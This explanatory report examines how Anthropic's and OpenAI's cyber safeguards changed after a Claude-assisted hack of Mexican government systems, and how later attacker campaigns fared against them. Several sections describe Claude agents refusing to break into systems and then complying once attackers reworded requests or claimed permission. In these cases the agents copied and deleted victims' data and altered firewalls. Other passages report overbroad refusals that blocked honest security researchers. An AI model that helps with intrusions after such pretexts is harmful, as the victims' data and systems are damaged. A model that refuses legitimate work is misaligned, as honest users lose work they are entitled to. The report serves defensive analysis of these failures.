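On 7 April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser and write working attacks on them, according to SecureWorld's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos Autonomously Discovers, Exploits Zero-Days* (2026). Anthropic gave access only to a limited group of infrastructure operators, industry partners and open-source developers through its Project Glasswing programme, so that they could begin securing the most important systems before similar models became widely available.

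Anthropic also used probes with this model. *Section 3*, hugobowne's summary of the cyber chapter of the model's system card, describes probes that monitor three categories of use alongside the restrictions on access. The restrictions probably provided most of the protection, because an anonymous attacker can't jailbreak a model they can't reach. Anthropic imposed them in response to what the new model could do, not to attacks on known flaws like those in Mexico.

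### Opus 4.7 and verified access

Anthropic released Opus 4.7 on 16 April to test its new safeguards on a less capable model before offering models like Mythos more widely. During training, it had also experimented with ways to reduce the model's hacking skills specifically. Help Net Security's *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7 with automated cybersecurity safeguards* described the same purpose for the release and didn't mention Mexico among the reasons.

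Anthropic set out the rules for this period in Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet*. It blocked two kinds of work by default:

- Prohibited use, which has little or no defensive purpose. Its examples were mass theft of data and writing ransomware. Ordinary applicants could not get an exemption.
- High-risk dual use, such as exploiting vulnerabilities and developing attack tools. Security professionals could apply for an exemption through the Cyber Verification Program, which was free and aimed to answer within two business days.

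Of the year's changes, this one is the most relevant to what went wrong in Mexico. A convincing claim to have permission should no longer have been enough to get help with a break-in, because someone at Anthropic had to approve the account first. Copying hundreds of millions of records also looks very much like the mass data theft that Anthropic blocked even for approved users. It is unclear whether the classifiers would have recognised it in practice, and Anthropic's rules give no catch rate.

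Approved users also had to let Anthropic retain their data. A company with a zero-retention agreement had to set up a separate workspace that the agreement didn't cover.

The complaints from honest users were specific and fairly convincing. AppSec Santa (2026) reports that Claude Code refused to discuss a malicious program aimed at Claude Code users during an analysis of the program. Helton got approval for dual-use work after a few days, but thought the remaining controls were closer to a suggestion not to write ransomware than to a hard barrier. These two accounts suggest that the blocks were too broad in some places and too weak in others, which is quite possible for a single classifier. Anthropic expected to reject some eligible applicants by mistake and to keep blocking some legitimate work by people it had approved.

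### Fable 5 and its weaker substitute

On 9 June Anthropic released a new model in two versions, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic (2026) described Fable 5 as the version for general use, with additional safeguards against high-risk tasks in areas such as biology and cybersecurity.

The system could now pass some flagged requests to an older, less capable model instead of returning an error. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, complained that it sent a "sometimes comically" broad range of biology questions to Opus 4.8. Fable users also had to accept 30 days of data retention, even if they did no security work.

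Passing a borderline request from Fable to Opus 4.8 usually serves an honest user better than refusing it, even if the answer is weaker. How well this protects against an attacker depends on what Opus 4.8 will do. Opus 4.8 had its own blocks because Anthropic's verification programme covered it, so requests that Fable passed down were still subject to safeguards. However, much of the Mexican attack was routine work that didn't need the best model available.

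Most of the public anger was about silent downgrades for work on AI development and chips, not hacking. Anthropic cited national security and the American lead in computing as reasons for these downgrades. Fortune (2026) reported on 11 June that Anthropic had changed course after the backlash. Silent downgrades are also a problem in security work, because a tester who gets a poor answer without knowing that another model wrote it may wrongly conclude that a system is safe.

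Anthropic kept this arrangement when it updated the model. Its *System Card* (2026) of 1 September again describes a general version, Fable 5.1, with extra safeguards for dual-use fields, and a Mythos version of the same model.

### The current rules

In October Anthropic replaced the single level of verified access with three tiers. The tiers now cover Mythos 5.2 (the counterpart of the current Fable 5.2), Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5. The table follows Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) as it stood at the start of December.

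| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main uses | Responding to incidents, analysing malware, confirming flaws | Authorised penetration testing, writing exploits and attack tools | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids |
| Who can apply | Individuals and organisations | Organisations only | Organisations only |
| Users | No default limit for organisations | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
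| Main evidence | Identity or business verification, description of the work | Proof of a real testing team or firm, plus background checks | Authority to test such systems, in a review involving the US government |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None |

No tier includes Fable. If Fable 5.2 blocks a verified professional's work, they therefore switch to Mythos, Opus or Sonnet with fewer restrictions, while everyone else keeps Fable with its safeguards on. Unverified users can still review code, fix known problems and sort through security alerts. In an earlier October version of the rules, Anthropic also included searching one's own source code for flaws among these permitted tasks, and warned that analysing malware or confirming that an exploit works might trigger a block.

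The attacker in the Mexican government hack claimed to be taking part in a bug bounty. Under the tiers, an individual bug bounty hunter can now get only Defense Access, which requires a government photo ID and possibly a live selfie, and does not include penetration testing. To get Anthropic's approval to have Claude break into a tax authority, the attacker would have had to pass as an established testing firm or an in-house team.

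Anthropic verifies who the users are and what work they do, but it relies on in-house and government teams to confirm that each test has permission. A dishonest employee of an approved firm could presumably use this access to attack a network without permission. Someone could also steal an approved account. Anthropic already requires Defense Access users to replace their API keys, the codes that give software access to Claude, at least every seven days. From 15 December it will ban long-lived keys in that tier and require phishing-resistant logins.

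Anthropic's mid-2026 rules listed mass data theft among the activities it blocked for everyone. Its current list of activities prohibited in every tier includes extortion, large-scale destruction of data and any request with a stated malicious purpose, but not data theft. The reason for the omission is unclear. Anthropic presents the list as incomplete, and the omission may be a deliberate allowance for red teams, which sometimes copy data to show that they can. It seems unlikely that Anthropic now considers mass data theft, the main harm in the Mexican case, acceptable.

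The changes also make it harder for honest applicants to get access. Small testing firms without an industry accreditation need a year-old business registration, two certified testers and a recent piece of client evidence. Anthropic is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers, and about those in countries where the government might force them to hand over access. It acknowledges that approved users will still have some requests blocked by mistake.

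At the time of the first of these changes, AI Skeptic's *LLMs, 0-days, and maybe bears, oh my* raised the more basic objection that misuse was probably impossible to prevent, because even a perfect filter on Claude would leave attackers with other companies' models. This is a good argument against expecting Anthropic to stop AI-assisted hacking by itself. It is a weaker argument against trying to prevent misuse, because the Mexican attacker also had access to an OpenAI model and still worked to get past Claude's refusals.

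## Changes to OpenAI's safeguards from February 2026

OpenAI has apparently never linked a change in its safeguards to the Mexican hack. Its February statement, as reported in ThePrint's *Hacker uses Anthropic’s AI chatbot Claude to steal Mexican tax & voter data* (2026), mentioned refusals and bans and thanked Gambit, but mentioned no new protection. Anthropic at least pointed to the probes in its latest model.

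OpenAI could have pointed to a similar change. On 5 February, 20 days before Bloomberg's story, it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for its coding agent Codex, with what it called its "most comprehensive cybersecurity safety stack to date" (Fortune, 2026). The attacker's recorded activity continued for about ten days after the release. The new safeguards were almost certainly not a response to the hack, because OpenAI had been testing a central part of them since December 2025 and apparently acted on the hack only after Gambit contacted it.

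The main reason OpenAI gave for later changes was its models' growing skill at hacking, though it sometimes credits a specific incident. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) attributes stricter controls on OpenAI's own training and testing to an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The Mexican case may have influenced OpenAI's staff without any public mention, but there is no evidence that it did.

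### The rating behind the safeguards

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework bases the precautions a model needs on how dangerous its abilities are. A model counts as High in cybersecurity if it removes a bottleneck to large-scale hacking, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets or by automating the discovery and exploitation of flaws useful to attackers.

GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model OpenAI treated as High for cybersecurity. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the model completed 80% of the company's simulated network attacks, compared with 53% for GPT-5.2-Codex. But it solved none of the challenges in a scenario-based test by Irregular, an outside security lab. OpenAI wrote that it had no definitive evidence that the model met the High threshold and was applying the label as a precaution. Its chief executive, Sam Altman,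 omitted this caveat on X, where he said the model "hits 'high'".

The rating depends on the hardest tasks a model can do. That is a sensible way to set priorities, but the attacker in the Mexican government hack used GPT-4.1 for far easier tasks.

### From a suspicious request to a ban

OpenAI described the following process for GPT-5.3-Codex:

1. The model answers ordinary dual-use questions but should refuse clearly harmful requests, such as help with stealing credentials.
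2. A fast classifier checks whether the conversation is about cybersecurity at all.
3. If it is, a slower model called the safety reasoner reads the prompts, the agent's actions and the answers. It sorts them into low-risk dual use, high-risk dual use and harmful actions.
4. The system can block the exchange or send the user's traffic to a less capable model, GPT-5.2.
5. The flag counts towards the account's record, which OpenAI tracks through strikes. Flagged sessions get further automated analysis, and staff review some of the high-risk ones.
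6. OpenAI can then warn the user, restrict access to its strongest models, or suspend or ban the account.

The last two steps are the most relevant to the Mexican case, in which Claude objected early but the attacker kept the account for weeks. A running record should make such a delay less likely. OpenAI hasn't published how many strikes lead to a ban, and its description doesn't make clear whether a refusal by the model counts as a strike if the monitor raises no flag.

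The switch to GPT-5.2 limits an attacker somewhat, since that model completed only 47% of the simulated attacks. But GPT-5.2 is much newer than GPT-4.1, so the switch would hardly have hindered someone who was satisfied with the older model.

OpenAI said in *Cyber Safety* that it planned to move from account-level to request-level checks in most cases. This would help honest developers, who could otherwise lose access to the better model for all their work because of a few flagged requests. The plan seems to concern only the switch to the weaker model. If it also applied to strikes, it would make campaigns harder to detect.

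### How the monitor performed in tests

OpenAI published test results for the monitor, and Anthropic appears to have published nothing comparable for its hacking detectors. OpenAI set the fast classifier to catch at least 90% of text about cybersecurity. It tested the safety reasoner on deliberately difficult examples, including jailbreaks that an earlier version had missed.

| Text checked | Share of harmful or high-risk examples caught | Share of flags that were correct |
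|---|---|---|
| Users' prompts | 77.8% | 37.1% |
| The model's answers | 88.8% | 24.1% |

About 63 of every 100 flags on prompts were therefore false alarms. OpenAI accepted this to miss fewer dangerous requests. If, hypothetically, a fifth of the test prompts were harmful, the monitor would have wrongly flagged about a third of the harmless ones.

The figures don't apply to ordinary traffic. Most everyday requests are easier to recognize as safe than these borderline examples, which would raise the share of flags that are correct, but dangerous requests are also much rarer, which would lower it. The error rates on ordinary traffic remain unpublished.

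OpenAI acknowledged that false alarms create a "needle-in-a-haystack" problem, which can delay the detection of real attackers. False alarms also annoy customers. *Improving transparency around automated Cyber Abuse enforcement*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, describes a developer getting a warning for what they considered normal software work. The reply to their appeal did not identify the prompt or the rule involved. This is one person's account, but one would expect such cases from a monitor tuned to catch as much as possible.

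Testers also spent 1,375 hours looking for jailbreaks that would get past the safety reasoner. They found six that worked on all six harmful requests OpenAI had given them, and 14 that worked on at least four. In a separate 2,151-hour exercise, they found 132 confirmed cases in which the monitor should have blocked something but didn't.

The UK government's AI Security Institute took about ten hours to develop a general jailbreak. With up to 200 tries per request, the jailbreak succeeded at least once on about 78% of the prohibited requests in the test.

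OpenAI concluded that the monitor needed more work but released the model, partly because users who manage a jailbreak still face detection and enforcement. This reasoning is fairly good for an attacker who needs 200 tries, because each failure gives OpenAI another chance to detect them. It is less reassuring if an attacker succeeds early, and the attacker in the Mexican government hack needed only about 40 minutes with Claude.

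### Verified access for security professionals

OpenAI launched its Trusted Access for Cyber programme on the same day as GPT-5.3-Codex. Individuals could verify their identity online, and companies could request access for whole teams. The supported uses included penetration testing, which Anthropic's current rules allow only for organisations.

At first, any logged-in user could use the model's stronger hacking abilities without proving their identity. Only people who often did high-risk work had to prove it to keep their access. An attacker could therefore have got some help before OpenAI asked for identification. The system card is a little confusing on this point, because OpenAI also wrote that it had trained the model to give only partial answers to high-risk dual-use questions.

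The default safeguards were stricter by the time of GPT-5.5. In an example OpenAI published, the ordinary version of the model won't write a working demonstration of an attack on a publicly known vulnerability. The user may instead see a warning that mentions the access programme and suggests rephrasing the request if the flag seems wrong. This helps honest users, but the Mexican attacker got past Claude's objections in roughly the same way, by describing the same work differently. OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* is firmer, telling users that changing the wording doesn't change whether a request is allowed.

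OpenAI says the programme is now called Daybreak Access and has two levels, Blue and Red. Blue access doesn't include OpenAI's specialist hacking models, and Red requires separate approval. Individuals also need a paid plan, extra account security and a physical security key. OpenAI gave existing users until 1 October to comply. A stolen password should therefore no longer be enough to take over a verified account.

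OpenAI told SecurityBrief and other outlets that it didn't think it should decide centrally "who gets to defend themselves", and that access should depend on verification and accountability. But verifying someone's identity doesn't establish that they have permission to test a particular network, and OpenAI leaves much of that check to the customer. It tells companies that build agents on its API to compare each sensitive action with the approved scope of the test and to reject anything outside it. This advice would help honest firms but wouldn't stop criminals, because they would ignore it.

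OpenAI also admitted that its identity checks could fail, and that banned users might return under new names.

### GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI says it strengthened its cyber safeguards with each launch after February. For GPT-5.6, it added "activation classifiers", which are essentially probes. OpenAI treated all three versions of GPT-5.6 as High.

GPT-6 Astra followed on 3 September as the first model with the top rating, Critical. OpenAI says that, with the right tools and access, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. In one internal test, it used two previously unknown flaws, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI planned to offer Astra widely but limit its most advanced hacking features to a small group of testers, as reported in Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*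 (2026).

OpenAI also trained Astra to refuse a broader range of dual-use requests from users it has flagged as potentially high-risk. Of OpenAI's changes that year, this one probably comes closest to fixing the weakness in Claude that the attacker in the Mexican hack exploited. When Claude refused a request, the attacker could change the story and try again, and Claude was no stricter than before. Astra should be more cautious with a user who has a suspicious history, provided that OpenAI's systems have flagged the user by then.

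OpenAI's newer jailbreak tests are also more like a persistent attack. An automated attacker adjusts its approach over several turns based on Astra's answers, and Astra passes only if it avoids giving unsafe help in every attempt. This is much harder than scoring well on average, because a model that resists 99% of independent attempts would resist 100 in a row only about 37% of the time. Astra did better than earlier models, and OpenAI ran the test without the classifiers that add further protection in its products.

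### What API customers face

The attacker reached GPT-4.1 through the API, so the API's safeguards matter more to this case than those in Codex. OpenAI now runs additional cyber checks in ChatGPT, Codex and the API, and can delay or withhold an answer in all three. But OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* notes that the API safeguards differ from those in Codex.

OpenAI's main penalty for API customers is to suspend their access to the models concerned when suspicious activity passes a certain threshold. The suspension apparently lasts seven days unless an appeal succeeds sooner. A business that serves many people can label its requests with a "safety identifier" for each user. OpenAI can then cut off one person, after warnings and a human review, without affecting the others. OpenAI recommends these identifiers but doesn't require them.

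The identifiers would probably have made no difference in the Mexican hack. The attacker's own program sent the data, so the attacker was presumably the API customer, and OpenAI could have closed the whole account without cutting off innocent users.

Customers with zero data retention also face blocks on individual requests, presumably because OpenAI can't review their conversations later.

The safeguards therefore cover API customers, though slightly differently from Codex users. More importantly, these extra API checks apply only to models rated High or Critical.

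### GPT-4.1 after the breach

GPT-4.1 almost certainly falls outside those checks. OpenAI released it in April 2025, almost ten months before it treated any model as High for cybersecurity, and there is no sign that it later raised GPT-4.1's rating. The model also predates the cyber-specific safety training that, according to SecurityBrief, OpenAI introduced with GPT-5.2. The API version is fixed and dated 14 April 2025, so its training presumably hasn't changed.

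GPT-4.1 still had some protection. OpenAI's usage policies prohibit using any of its products for malicious hacking, and its abuse monitoring covers API use by default. OpenAI's help page doesn't limit the additional checks to particular models, so some of those checks may run on GPT-4.1. OpenAI could clarify this by listing the covered models in its documentation.

The company meanwhile withdrew GPT-4.1 in stages.

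| Date | Newer models | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex arrives with the new monitoring | Available in ChatGPT and the API |
| 13 February 2026 | No change | Leaves ChatGPT, stays in the API |
| 1 June 2026 | GitHub recommends GPT-5.5 as the replacement | Leaves GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant |
| 3 September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra arrives with stricter refusals for flagged users | Still in the API |
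| 14 October 2026 | GPT-6 Luna is the recommended replacement | OpenAI announces the API shutdown |
| 14 January 2027 | No change announced | Planned API shutdown |

OpenAI removed GPT-4.1 from ChatGPT at about the time the attacker's recorded activity stopped, but the timing is very likely a coincidence. According to Generation Digital's *OpenAI Retires Older GPT Models*, OpenAI removed three other models from ChatGPT on the same day to simplify the product, and left the API unchanged. GPT-4.1's removal from Copilot, recorded in GitHub's *GPT-4.1 deprecated* (2026), did not affect the API either.

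If OpenAI keeps to its schedule, GPT-4.1 will have remained available through the API for almost eleven months after Bloomberg's story. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before retiring generally available models, unless safety or compliance concerns require a faster timeline. It gave six months' notice for GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, but only three for GPT-4.1. The Mexican hack is an unlikely explanation for the shorter notice, because GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini also got three months and have the same shutdown date.

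There is a reasonable case for concentrating safeguards on the newest models. They can do far more damage, and better monitoring of GPT-4.1 might not have prevented much of the analysis, because an attacker who lost access to it could probably have sorted the server data with a freely downloadable model.

Monitoring could still have exposed the operation. The attacker sent OpenAI technical data from 305 of the tax authority's servers, and if someone at OpenAI had noticed, they could have warned the authority or Anthropic. Nobody would have had that chance if the attacker had used a downloaded model. This is a good reason to monitor older models closely for as long as they are on sale, even if they are not capable enough to be rated High.

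### The threat reports of 2026

OpenAI doesn't appear to have described the Mexican case in any of its 2026 threat reports. Much of the evidence in its February report, on scams and influence operations, came from the previous autumn, so the hack may have happened too late to be included. Timing doesn't explain the case's absence from OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026), on influence accounts linked to China.

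That year OpenAI also disclosed a scam network in Cambodia, which TechRadar covered in August in *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT*. In September the company published *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, about an attempt to extract its models' hidden reasoning to copy their abilities. OpenAI dated the first activity in that campaign to the first week of July, but it has never given a comparable date for the Mexican attacker.

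In one case in the February report, OpenAI banned a group of ChatGPT accounts and one API customer that were running a partly automated romance scam, probably from Cambodia, against men in Indonesia. The scammers used the API to power a chatbot that talked to victims. So OpenAI could catch at least some automated misuse of its API around the time of the Mexican hack. But these scammers also used ChatGPT to do their accounts and daily reports, and one gave "scammer" as their occupation when asking for tax advice. OpenAI probably had much less evidence of misuse from the program that processed the Mexican server data.

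OpenAI has published little on how many attackers it stops. Its last known running total, from October 2025, is more than 40 networks (OpenAI, 2025). That total covers scams and propaganda as well as hacking, and one network can include many accounts. OpenAI appears to have published no figure for hacking-related bans in 2026, so outsiders cannot tell whether the strike system has led to more of them.

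## Misuse cases reported after the changes

The hacking cases published since February 2026 do not show that Anthropic or OpenAI now stops such campaigns sooner. Several lasted weeks, and in the three cases with the fullest records, someone outside the AI companies found the evidence. The table compares the main cases with the Mexican hack. Its durations are rough because they mostly measure the period covered by surviving records, not how long a company took to notice.

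| Case | Dates | Model | Who found it | Known length | What the AI company did |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mexican government hack | Late December 2025 to mid-February 2026 | Claude (version undisclosed), GPT-4.1 | Gambit | About seven weeks | Banned accounts, apparently after Gambit's tip |
| Attacker with stolen copies of Claude Code | February to about June 2026 | Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2-Codex | Owner of a hacked server | Up to about four months | No known response |
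| Aur0ra ransomware gang | 8 April to 21 May 2026 | Claude Sonnet 4.5, through Cursor | Gambit | About six weeks | No known response |
| Lone political hacker | Spring 2026 | Claude (version undisclosed) | Anthropic, from an undisclosed lead | A month | Disrupted the activity |
| ShinyHunters affiliates | Undisclosed | Claude (version undisclosed) | Anthropic | About three weeks on one stolen key | Banned accounts, contacted authorities and victims |
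| Suspected affiliate of The Gentlemen | Late June 2026 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gambit | Six break-ins in late June, two earlier | No known response |

### A ransomware campaign in June 2026

The June case is the best test of Anthropic's changes because it came more than two months after Claude Code began blocking hacking requests. Gambit described it in August, and Help Net Security summarised the findings in *Attackers turn to AI for help identifying files worth stealing*. The attacker used Claude Code against six organisations, including an Australian energy utility and companies in finance, manufacturing and food services. Gambit linked the attacker, with medium confidence, to The Gentlemen, a group that supplies ransomware to affiliates who carry out the attacks.

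Claude picked out the most useful machines on the victims' networks, wrote malicious scripts and changed firewall rules. At one victim, it ranked the databases by importance at the attacker's request. It also copied two databases, transferred one copy to the attacker's machine and then deleted that copy from the victim's server.

During an attack on another victim, Claude refused to continue because it recognised a live business system and had no confirmation that the owner had agreed to a test. It complied after the attacker claimed to have permission and repeated the request. This failure was almost the same as the one in Mexico, and it came four months after Anthropic's representative had pointed to the company's new probes.

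It is less clear which safeguard failed. Anthropic's rules at the time were supposed to block unverified users from doing exploitation work on its Opus and Sonnet models, but they may not have covered Sonnet 4.6. The classifiers may also have missed the requests, or the attacker may have used someone else's approved account. Anthropic said in June that it had updated its classifiers to detect the highest-risk attackers and expanded its probes, but those updates may have come too late. Anthropic isn't known to have commented on Gambit's findings, so it is unclear whether it had already noticed the attacker.

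Claude's mistakes may have given the victims a better chance of noticing the attacks. At the Australian utility, it edited a firewall's configuration and the device became unreachable. Elsewhere, it left descriptions and labels that could reveal the attack. A security team could have investigated either sign without Anthropic's help.

### Attacks with older models

Gambit also found the Aur0ra case, in files on a server that the gang had accidentally exposed to the internet. The files included 28 chat sessions with an agent in Cursor, a coding tool owned by SpaceX. According to *Russian-speaking cybercriminals used SpaceX’s Cursor AI tool to hack seven companies* (Satter, 2026), the agent ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the hackers told it the work was part of a simulation. The agent refused a handful of times, but the hackers almost always got around the refusals.

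OODA Loop's *Ransomware Operator Ran Cursor Agent Inside Ten Victim Networks* gives Gambit's count of ten target organisations, whereas Reuters reported that at least seven companies were breached. Reuters could not establish how much the agent had contributed to each break-in. Gambit's Eyal Sela estimated that the agent probably made the hackers 30 to 50% faster.

Anthropic, Cursor and SpaceX did not reply to Reuters. The logs stop on 21 May, but nothing suggests that any of the three companies ended the campaign that day.

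Cursor's role also complicates enforcement. Anthropic's direct customer was presumably Cursor, which held the hackers' user accounts. Anthropic could block individual requests, but it would have needed Cursor's help to remove one user without cutting off Cursor's other users.

In the case that involves both companies, the attacker used Claude Code for most of the work and OpenAI's Codex for a little of it. The case became known when the owner of a hacked server downloaded the attacker's files and gave them to OALABS, a malware research group. Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026) reported that the files documented breaches of at least 14 companies, often after instructions as vague as "recon this".

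OALABS's *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies* reports only ten policy blocks in more than 1,000 of the attacker's sessions, nine from Claude and one from Codex. The attacker usually got past them by rewording the request. The attacker used Codex much less than Claude, so the counts don't show that Codex is more permissive.

Most of the blocks also came after the break-in. According to Help Net Security, both agents objected mainly when the attacker asked how to make money from stolen data. A block at that stage would do little to help the victim unless it also led someone to check the account and warn the company.

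Claude's safeguards, which had let nearly all of the attack through, repeatedly blocked OALABS researchers by mistake while they were building a tool to analyse the attacker's logs. The researchers still argued against broader refusals, because attackers could switch to less restrictive models, while honest testers would find it harder to do without the help.

This case is better evidence about the decision to keep older models available than about the newest safeguards. Opus 4.5 came just before the first Claude model with probes for hacking, and GPT-5.2-Codex came just before the first model that OpenAI treated as High for cybersecurity. GPT-5.2-Codex is also closely related to GPT-5.2, the model OpenAI chose to receive suspicious traffic.

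OpenAI's 2026 threat reports are not known to include a break-in campaign with start and end dates, so they offer little for comparison. Most of the evidence on hacking with its newer models therefore comes from outsiders. One example is the OALABS case. In another, Gambit found that the operator of Zerofot, a scheme for stealing passwords and access keys, had built its main tool, a scanner, with Codex and Claude Code. Scanners also have legitimate uses, so this is weaker evidence of a failure at OpenAI than the logged break-ins are.

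### The campaigns in Anthropic's September report

Anthropic's report of 10 September, which omits the Mexican case, gives the duration of two misuse cases. One involved suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective that steals data and threatens to publish it. According to Anthropic, they took AI keys from several victims and used one of the keys for about three weeks. In that time they broke into a French retail chain, probed an identity platform and continued an attack on a nonprofit.

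The three weeks cover only the use of the key. The affiliates were hacking before they got it, and some of them used Claude in other ways. It is also unclear whether Anthropic, the key's owner or the hackers stopped the use of the key. The difference between these three weeks and the seven weeks in Mexico therefore doesn't show that detection became twice as fast.

The affiliates took more than a terabyte of data from a technology provider, including millions of payment card records, and got into airline systems holding tens of millions of passenger records. One affiliate breached a software company and extracted data belonging to about 200 of the company's customers. Anthropic banned the accounts it had linked to the group and worked with authorities, other companies and victims to address the threat.

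In the other case, a French-speaking hacker working alone in spring 2026 attacked political parties, media outlets, think tanks and their software suppliers. The hacker ran the campaign for a month entirely on stolen keys. Anthropic tracked 42 targets and found that the hacker had broken into at least 14. The stolen data included party donor and member records, a mailbox of 15,000 messages and about 140,000 records of people's political opinions. The hacker also built a dark web service where anyone could search by name for people associated with the targeted movement.

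Anthropic acted too late to protect the victims' data in both cases, because the political hacker had already set up a leak site and the ShinyHunters affiliates had put stolen material on a public website. But its actions may have protected later targets.

The report gives no overall length for its other large hacking campaigns. One, by a Chinese-speaking group with about 50 targets, must have lasted at least a month, since one of its automated searches found more than a dozen possible unknown flaws in a single month. Check Point Research independently found that several criminal operations in March and April had relied on Claude Code for campaigns of several weeks. At least one other campaign may have lasted much longer. iTnews' *Attacker embeds Claude Code in mass credential harvesting op* describes an exposed server, active since at least September 2025, from which an attacker assisted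 by Claude Code carried out more than 900 successful exploits, but the server's age doesn't establish how long the attacker had been using Claude.

Detection would have to become much faster to prevent the first theft. In one ShinyHunters break-in, the attacker went from a single stolen developer token to full control of the victim's cloud systems in about three hours. Another affiliate collected over 2,100 sets of login tokens from more than 40 companies in about 34 hours.

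### No hacking found on Fable or Mythos

Anthropic reported finding no malicious hacking activity on Claude Fable or Mythos. All of its cyber cases involved Haiku, Sonnet or Opus models. Anthropic credited this to safeguards that greatly reduce the newer models' ability to carry out harmful cyber tasks.

This is mildly encouraging, but it might be true for at least three other reasons. The general-use model, Fable 5, came out on 9 June, so it was available for only about 12 weeks of a period that began in December. Mythos was open only to approved users. Attackers also had little need for either model, because Sonnet 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6 were good enough for Aur0ra and the June ransomware campaign. The statement also covers only what Anthropic found, and it may have missed some misuse.

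Some attackers want the strongest models. A Russian-speaking criminal who had previously attacked hotel booking platforms targeted about 30 AI companies in roughly four days, with the stated aim of reaching a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released. Anthropic says the criminal tried more than a dozen approaches and every attempt failed, which is decent evidence that restricting access can work even against a persistent attacker.

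The safeguards on Fable and Mythos may therefore be better, but so far they seem to have limited attackers to older Claude models rather than kept them off Claude altogether. That would still be worthwhile if the older models are much less dangerous, but the difference is probably small for routine break-ins into poorly protected systems, like those in Mexico. Anthropic could make the comparison much more informative by publishing, for each model, the number of accounts banned for hacking per million sessions and the dates when the misuse began.

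### How stolen keys weaken account bans

Anthropic notes that a thief can sell a stolen API key or use it to run attacks at the owner's expense, with the activity attributed to the owner. In every case it described, the thieves had taken the keys from customers or their suppliers, without breaking into Anthropic's systems.

Bans are less effective against stolen keys. The account belongs to an innocent business, so closing it punishes the victim and may shut down a product that many people use. Cancelling only the key is fairer, but a thief who has more keys can switch to another. The political hacker had software that did this automatically.

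Identity checks also help less, because the company has verified the account's owner and not the thief. The owner's normal traffic hides the attack too. The Mexican attacker sent Claude an average of about 22 prompts a day. Those prompts would be the whole record on a personal account, but only about 1% of the traffic on the account of a business that sends 2,000 a day, and a review of that account's general behaviour could easily overlook them.

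Help Net Security reported that Zerofot collected 2,975 working keys and other credentials, about 60 a day, from 1,742 victims' machines between 5 April and 23 May. They included credentials for cloud services and servers as well as for OpenAI and Anthropic, so only some would have given access to a model. The attacker in the OALABS case had several stolen copies of Claude Code. Anthropic found a group that advertised cheap access to Claude, secretly gave its customers a different model and stole their Anthropic logins to sell to other resellers.

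OpenAI faces the same problem. The Russian-speaking criminal who attacked AI companies got production keys for several providers from one of those companies. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) reported that some of the hackers Cisco's researchers studied appeared to be using compromised business AI accounts and API tokens instead of paying for access, but it didn't name the AI companies affected.

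Misuse can still be detected when the attacker uses a stolen key. Classifiers and probes examine the purpose of a request, regardless of whose account it comes from, and a coding session aimed at another organisation's network should look unusual on the account of a company that runs a shopping assistant, for example. The key's owner may also notice unexpected charges. Short-lived keys, which Anthropic is introducing for some verified security professionals, limit how long a thief can use each one. If every key had expired after seven days, the ShinyHunters affiliates would have had to steal a replacement at least twice to continue for three weeks.

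The ShinyHunters case raises a related doubt about verifying people by their record of security research. One affiliate claimed to have earned legitimate bug bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies that the affiliate had hacked and extorted. If that is true, a genuine research record would not have been enough to distinguish this person from an honest tester.

### Cisco Talos on the results of refusals

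In an August 2026 study, Talos, the threat research arm of the networking company Cisco, examined a large collection of AI session records that attackers had accidentally left online. The records came from tools including Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini. Talos concluded that the models' safeguards gave little protection and that most of the attackers got the help they wanted without sophisticated tricks. It found this "across the board", in products from different companies. Nick Biasini of Talos advised companies not to trust the models' guardrails.

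Some refusals had an effect. Cisco Talos describes a Spanish-speaking attacker who spent a lot of time trying to persuade a commercial model to help, then moved to an uncensored one that did the work quickly. The commercial model's refusals worked, but they didn't protect the attacker's victims, who included more than 1,300 users of one app. In another case, a model built a basic version of an attacker's tool for knocking websites offline before it started objecting.

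Talos also found that the attackers' skill still mattered a great deal. Novices could produce working tools but struggled to improve them or get much further. One moderately skilled hacker aimed an AI-built system at 9,180 machines and collected data from 54, or about 0.6%.

Anthropic is more alarmed, writing that sophisticated attacks "no longer require sophisticated attackers". The OALABS case partly supports both views. An inexperienced attacker breached at least 14 companies, but the logs contain no evidence that he made money from the breaches, and he revealed his identity by asking Claude to edit his CV. AI seems to have helped him much more with breaking in than with the rest of the crime.

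The Talos findings are good evidence that the problem in Mexico was not unusual. They are less useful for judging the changes made since February, because Talos's conclusion covers many models and products together.

### Why published cases cannot give a detection rate

Published cases aren't enough to calculate a detection rate, which is the number of attackers a company catches divided by the number who misuse its models. They don't show how many attackers misused the models in total, and Anthropic published only a selection of its cases, so the number it caught is also unknown.

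The way cases are discovered also affects which kinds are reported. Gambit, Talos and OALABS relied on records that attackers had left where others could find them, so careful attackers are largely missing. The companies' own cases include only the people their systems detected. The law firm Mishcon de Reya adds that capable attackers may use open-source models or other providers to avoid Anthropic's monitoring, so Anthropic's data probably understate their activity.

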